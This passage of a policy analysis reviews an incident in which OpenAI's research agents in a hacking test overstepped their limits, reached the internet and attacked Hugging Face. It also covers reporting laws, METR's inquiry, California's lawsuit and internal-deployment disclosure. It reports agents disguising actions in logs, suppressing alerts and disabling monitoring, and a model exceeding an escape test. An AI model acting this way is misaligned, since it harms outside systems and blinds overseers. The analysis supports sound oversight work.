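If the reporting period began on 20 July, every deadline would fall after OpenAI had publicly disclosed the incident. If it began with the first alert on 27 June, New York's three-day deadline would fall 11 days before the break-in, and California's 15-day deadline would fall on the break-in's second day. Starting the period on 27 June instead of 20 July would make a deadline 23 days earlier, while shortening the period from 15 days to three would make it 12 days earlier.

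None of the three laws would clearly have started a reporting deadline in June. The on-call staff thought the test could continue, and a company is unlikely to report an event as critical if its staff think it is routine. A better rule would list events that an engineer can recognise without judging the danger, such as an agent reaching the internet without permission or gaining administrator control of a system. Staff would then have had to report around 26 May, on 5 July, or both.

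Such a rule would also produce many reports about harmless faults. A short message to the board's staff would suit these events better than a formal filing with the state. The staff would probably find the messages worth reading even if only a third of them turned out to matter.

The benefits committee would need its own definition too, because wrongly rejecting several hundred claims would fall far below California's thresholds. It could require a notice within three days whenever an employee finds the same error in ten or more claims. The three days should start when the employee finds the error, not when a manager agrees it is serious.

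### What METR could examine

METR's inquiry was unusually open by the standards of AI companies. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices across three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI gave them the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 records of agents' actions and unedited reasoning. METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the material.

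When METR told OpenAI that the records from its first visit were incomplete, the company invited it back and supplied more, and METR substantially revised its report. An overseer who visits once and accepts the first set of files may therefore get a misleading picture, even if the company is trying to help.

OpenAI also chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove any information that was not already public. METR said that, except where its report notes otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR also admitted that it did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of its drafting decisions. This is a weakness in an inquiry that depends on an invitation, although METR deserves credit for disclosing it.

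More importantly for the board, the two sides agreed to leave out OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes. METR did not examine why the test continued after 27 June or when executives and directors learned of the problem. The only detailed account of those decisions comes from OpenAI.

Investigators must also consider whether an agent has changed the evidence. METR found that agents had disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the records it evaluated. The cases it noticed were small, obvious tests, but it couldn't rule out having missed better-disguised ones. A review body that requests logs after an incident should also ask whether the agents could have edited them.

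Before its report came out, METR had proposed that independent researchers investigate serious misbehaviour by AI agents more fully, including which training caused it and whether the company's fixes would work. According to The Decoder, METR thought a full inquiry could take weeks or months, but narrower ones could establish basic facts sooner. In this case, the narrower inquiry took until 26 August, 37 days after OpenAI identified its own role. It would help a board to ask for a one-page account, due within the first week, of who knew what, and to leave questions about the agents' reasoning for later.

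### California's lawsuit

On 4 August, a group of state attorneys general sent OpenAI a letter on the letterhead of the Iowa Attorney General (2026). The letter described an intrusion lasting several days. Alabama, which had joined the letter, opened an investigation later that month.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses the company of knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and of misleading the public about safety. He wants a judge to declare OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance and order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that he also called the attack "entirely foreseeable".

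California still has to prove these allegations. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appears to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to OpenAI's published reports, its stronger safeguards and its new system for spotting agents that depart from their instructions.

Pusateri has a point about other companies. KQED described how Anthropic challenged an early version of its Mythos model to escape from an isolated system, and the model went further than the researcher had asked. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers to have disclosed failures of this kind. By late September, three of the six companies that signed the White House accord had disclosed one, reportedly including Meta. But these disclosures don't bear directly on whether OpenAI took reasonable precautions in June, when it had already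 received an alert.

Both sides could use the timeline in court. It shows that OpenAI announced its role within about a day of discovering it, which is hard to describe as a cover-up, but also that staff had seen agents break the rules and let the tests continue.

### Protection for employees who speak up

An employee who saw the agents on the internet in May might have warned the board or the state. Under SB 53, a developer can't punish certain employees for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway.

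Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns. The person who raises a concern gets a monthly update on the investigation, and officers and directors must see the concerns and the company's responses at least once a quarter. If a concern accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to show it to that person.

This is the only part of SB 53 that requires a developer to share safety warnings with its directors, but it could still be too slow. If the company shared concerns at the end of each quarter, a warning sent on 26 May would have reached OpenAI's directors on 30 June, 11 days before the break-in. A warning sent on 5 July would not have reached them until 30 September. A company can easily do better by sending urgent concerns to one director within a day.

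The protections also apply only to a "covered employee", someone whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains shared software might not qualify, although she may be the first to see an agent misusing it. California's general whistleblower law still protects her if she reports a violation, but in May she might reasonably have thought no law had been broken.

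*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) found no whistleblower protections in New York's act as of January 2026. A developer's board can close this gap without waiting for legislators by promising that any employee may write to it about safety and that managers will not learn who did.

### Why reports go missing

Broader laws probably would not have led anyone to report the July incident, because most of the people who saw part of it did not recognise it as an incident. Staff report what they think is unusual, and the responders in June saw agents hacking in a hacking test. Staff also get used to small violations that do no visible harm.

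Incident reporting systems can miss most of the harm they are meant to record. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department estimated that hospitals' systems captured only about 14% of the harm that Medicare patients suffered in hospital. Hospitals and AI companies are too different for a board to use this figure to estimate how many AI incidents it is missing. But AI incidents may be harder to notice, because hospital staff are trained to watch for harm and can usually see the patient, whereas an AI agent's actions may be buried in thousands of pages of logs.

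Nobody has published a similar estimate for AI developers. Starting in 2028, Illinois's auditors could produce one by comparing a random sample of a developer's logs with its incident reports.

Companies also have reason to say little because what they publish can be used against them in court. In early October, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. California's lawsuit cites that disclosure, along with OpenAI's research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise.

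SB 53 only partly deals with this fear. It keeps incident reports from the public, but the attorney general can evidently see them, since the law allows him to pass them to other officials, and only he can sue for the law's penalties. The state could reduce the fear by charging much lower penalties for violations that a company reports promptly. It should not forgive the harm itself, or a company could escape responsibility for an attack by reporting it.

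The October disclosure may also fit SB 53's fourth kind of incident better than the July break-in does, since the agents it describes were doing internal work. A report would have been due if they had used deception to disable the monitoring and this showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed one.

### Models that outsiders never see

Internal use makes all of these problems worse, because outsiders cannot raise an alarm about a model they have never heard of. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in February 2026 a watchdog group claimed OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released a new coding model. OpenAI disputed the claim, but the group could make it because it knew the model existed. Nobody outside OpenAI knew about the research model until it had attacked Hugging Face.

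Kwon and Casper identify three weaknesses in how the laws treat internal use. First, California and New York both require developers to review their safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines that word. Second, the laws rely on periodic reviews, while a company can change an internal model every day. Developers have to summarise their assessments every three months, and neither law says which changes require an earlier update. Third, the summaries do not include the underlying test data, and nobody independent checks them.

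New York will also require large developers to register. Officials will then know which companies to watch, but not which models they use internally. A proposed federal law would go further in one way, by letting officials request a model's code, data and weights. But Kwon and Casper point out that officials could enforce it only when a company released a system, so a company could use a dangerous model internally for years without breaking it.

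Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, suggest what better summaries would contain:

| Subject | Examples of what the company would disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones, and their scores on tests of AI research |
| Usage | Which tasks they do, how long they work without human direction, and what share of changes to training a human expert reviews |
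| Safeguards | What monitoring covers them, and how staff have tried to defeat it |
| Governance | Which uses are banned, who has access, and how staff report and respond to incidents |

They would have companies update the test scores after each major change to an internal model, or every 90 days if that comes sooner. The public would get a summary, while regulators and trusted outsiders would get the sensitive details. This division seems sensible, because competitors could learn a lot from how much computing power a company gives its internal models, and might respond by automating their own research faster.

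The question about monitoring would have been the most useful one at OpenAI. Before July, the company used its tool for reading agents' reasoning on a significant majority of its internal coding agents, but not on the agents in its hacking tests. A director who saw both facts might have asked why the agents in the hacking tests, which had fewer safeguards, also had less monitoring.

But the research model might not have appeared in such a summary. Charnock and colleagues define an internally deployed model as one that does important work for the developer, such as writing code or running evaluations. In July, the research model was itself being evaluated. Only a small number of staff used it, and OpenAI never meant to release it. Rules about internal use should therefore also cover models being tested if they can run commands or reach shared systems.

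### Reports need someone to read them

SB 53 requires an incident report to include only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. The Office of Emergency Services must review each report from a developer, but the law sets no deadline and does not require the office to investigate. From January 2027, the office must send legislators and the governor an annual report with anonymised totals, so legislators won't learn from it which company was responsible for an incident. If the office publishes in January, an incident from the previous February will be 11 months old.

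The law is right to require only a short report at first, because a short report can be sent quickly. But whoever receives the report then has to know what to ask next. Suppose OpenAI had reported on 30 June that agents in a hacking test were using shared software to exchange messages, and that staff had decided not to stop the test. An emergency planner might have filed the report away without following up. Someone who understood AI agents would have asked whether the agents could also reach the internet, which a team at OpenAI had already seen them do.

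If six large developers each sent four summaries of internal risk and two incident reports a year, the state would receive 36 documents, or three a month. Two people with technical training could read each one the day it arrived, call the company and compare its answer with other companies' reports. They would need help with an incident like July's, which took three specialists six days on site and a lot of computing power, but they could decide when to ask for it.

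A company's board also needs at least one such reader. On 27 June, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert, and its staff traced the alert to the right test and found the message board during the investigation. But the company had no one with both the standing to call a director and the time to connect the alert with what another team had seen in May.
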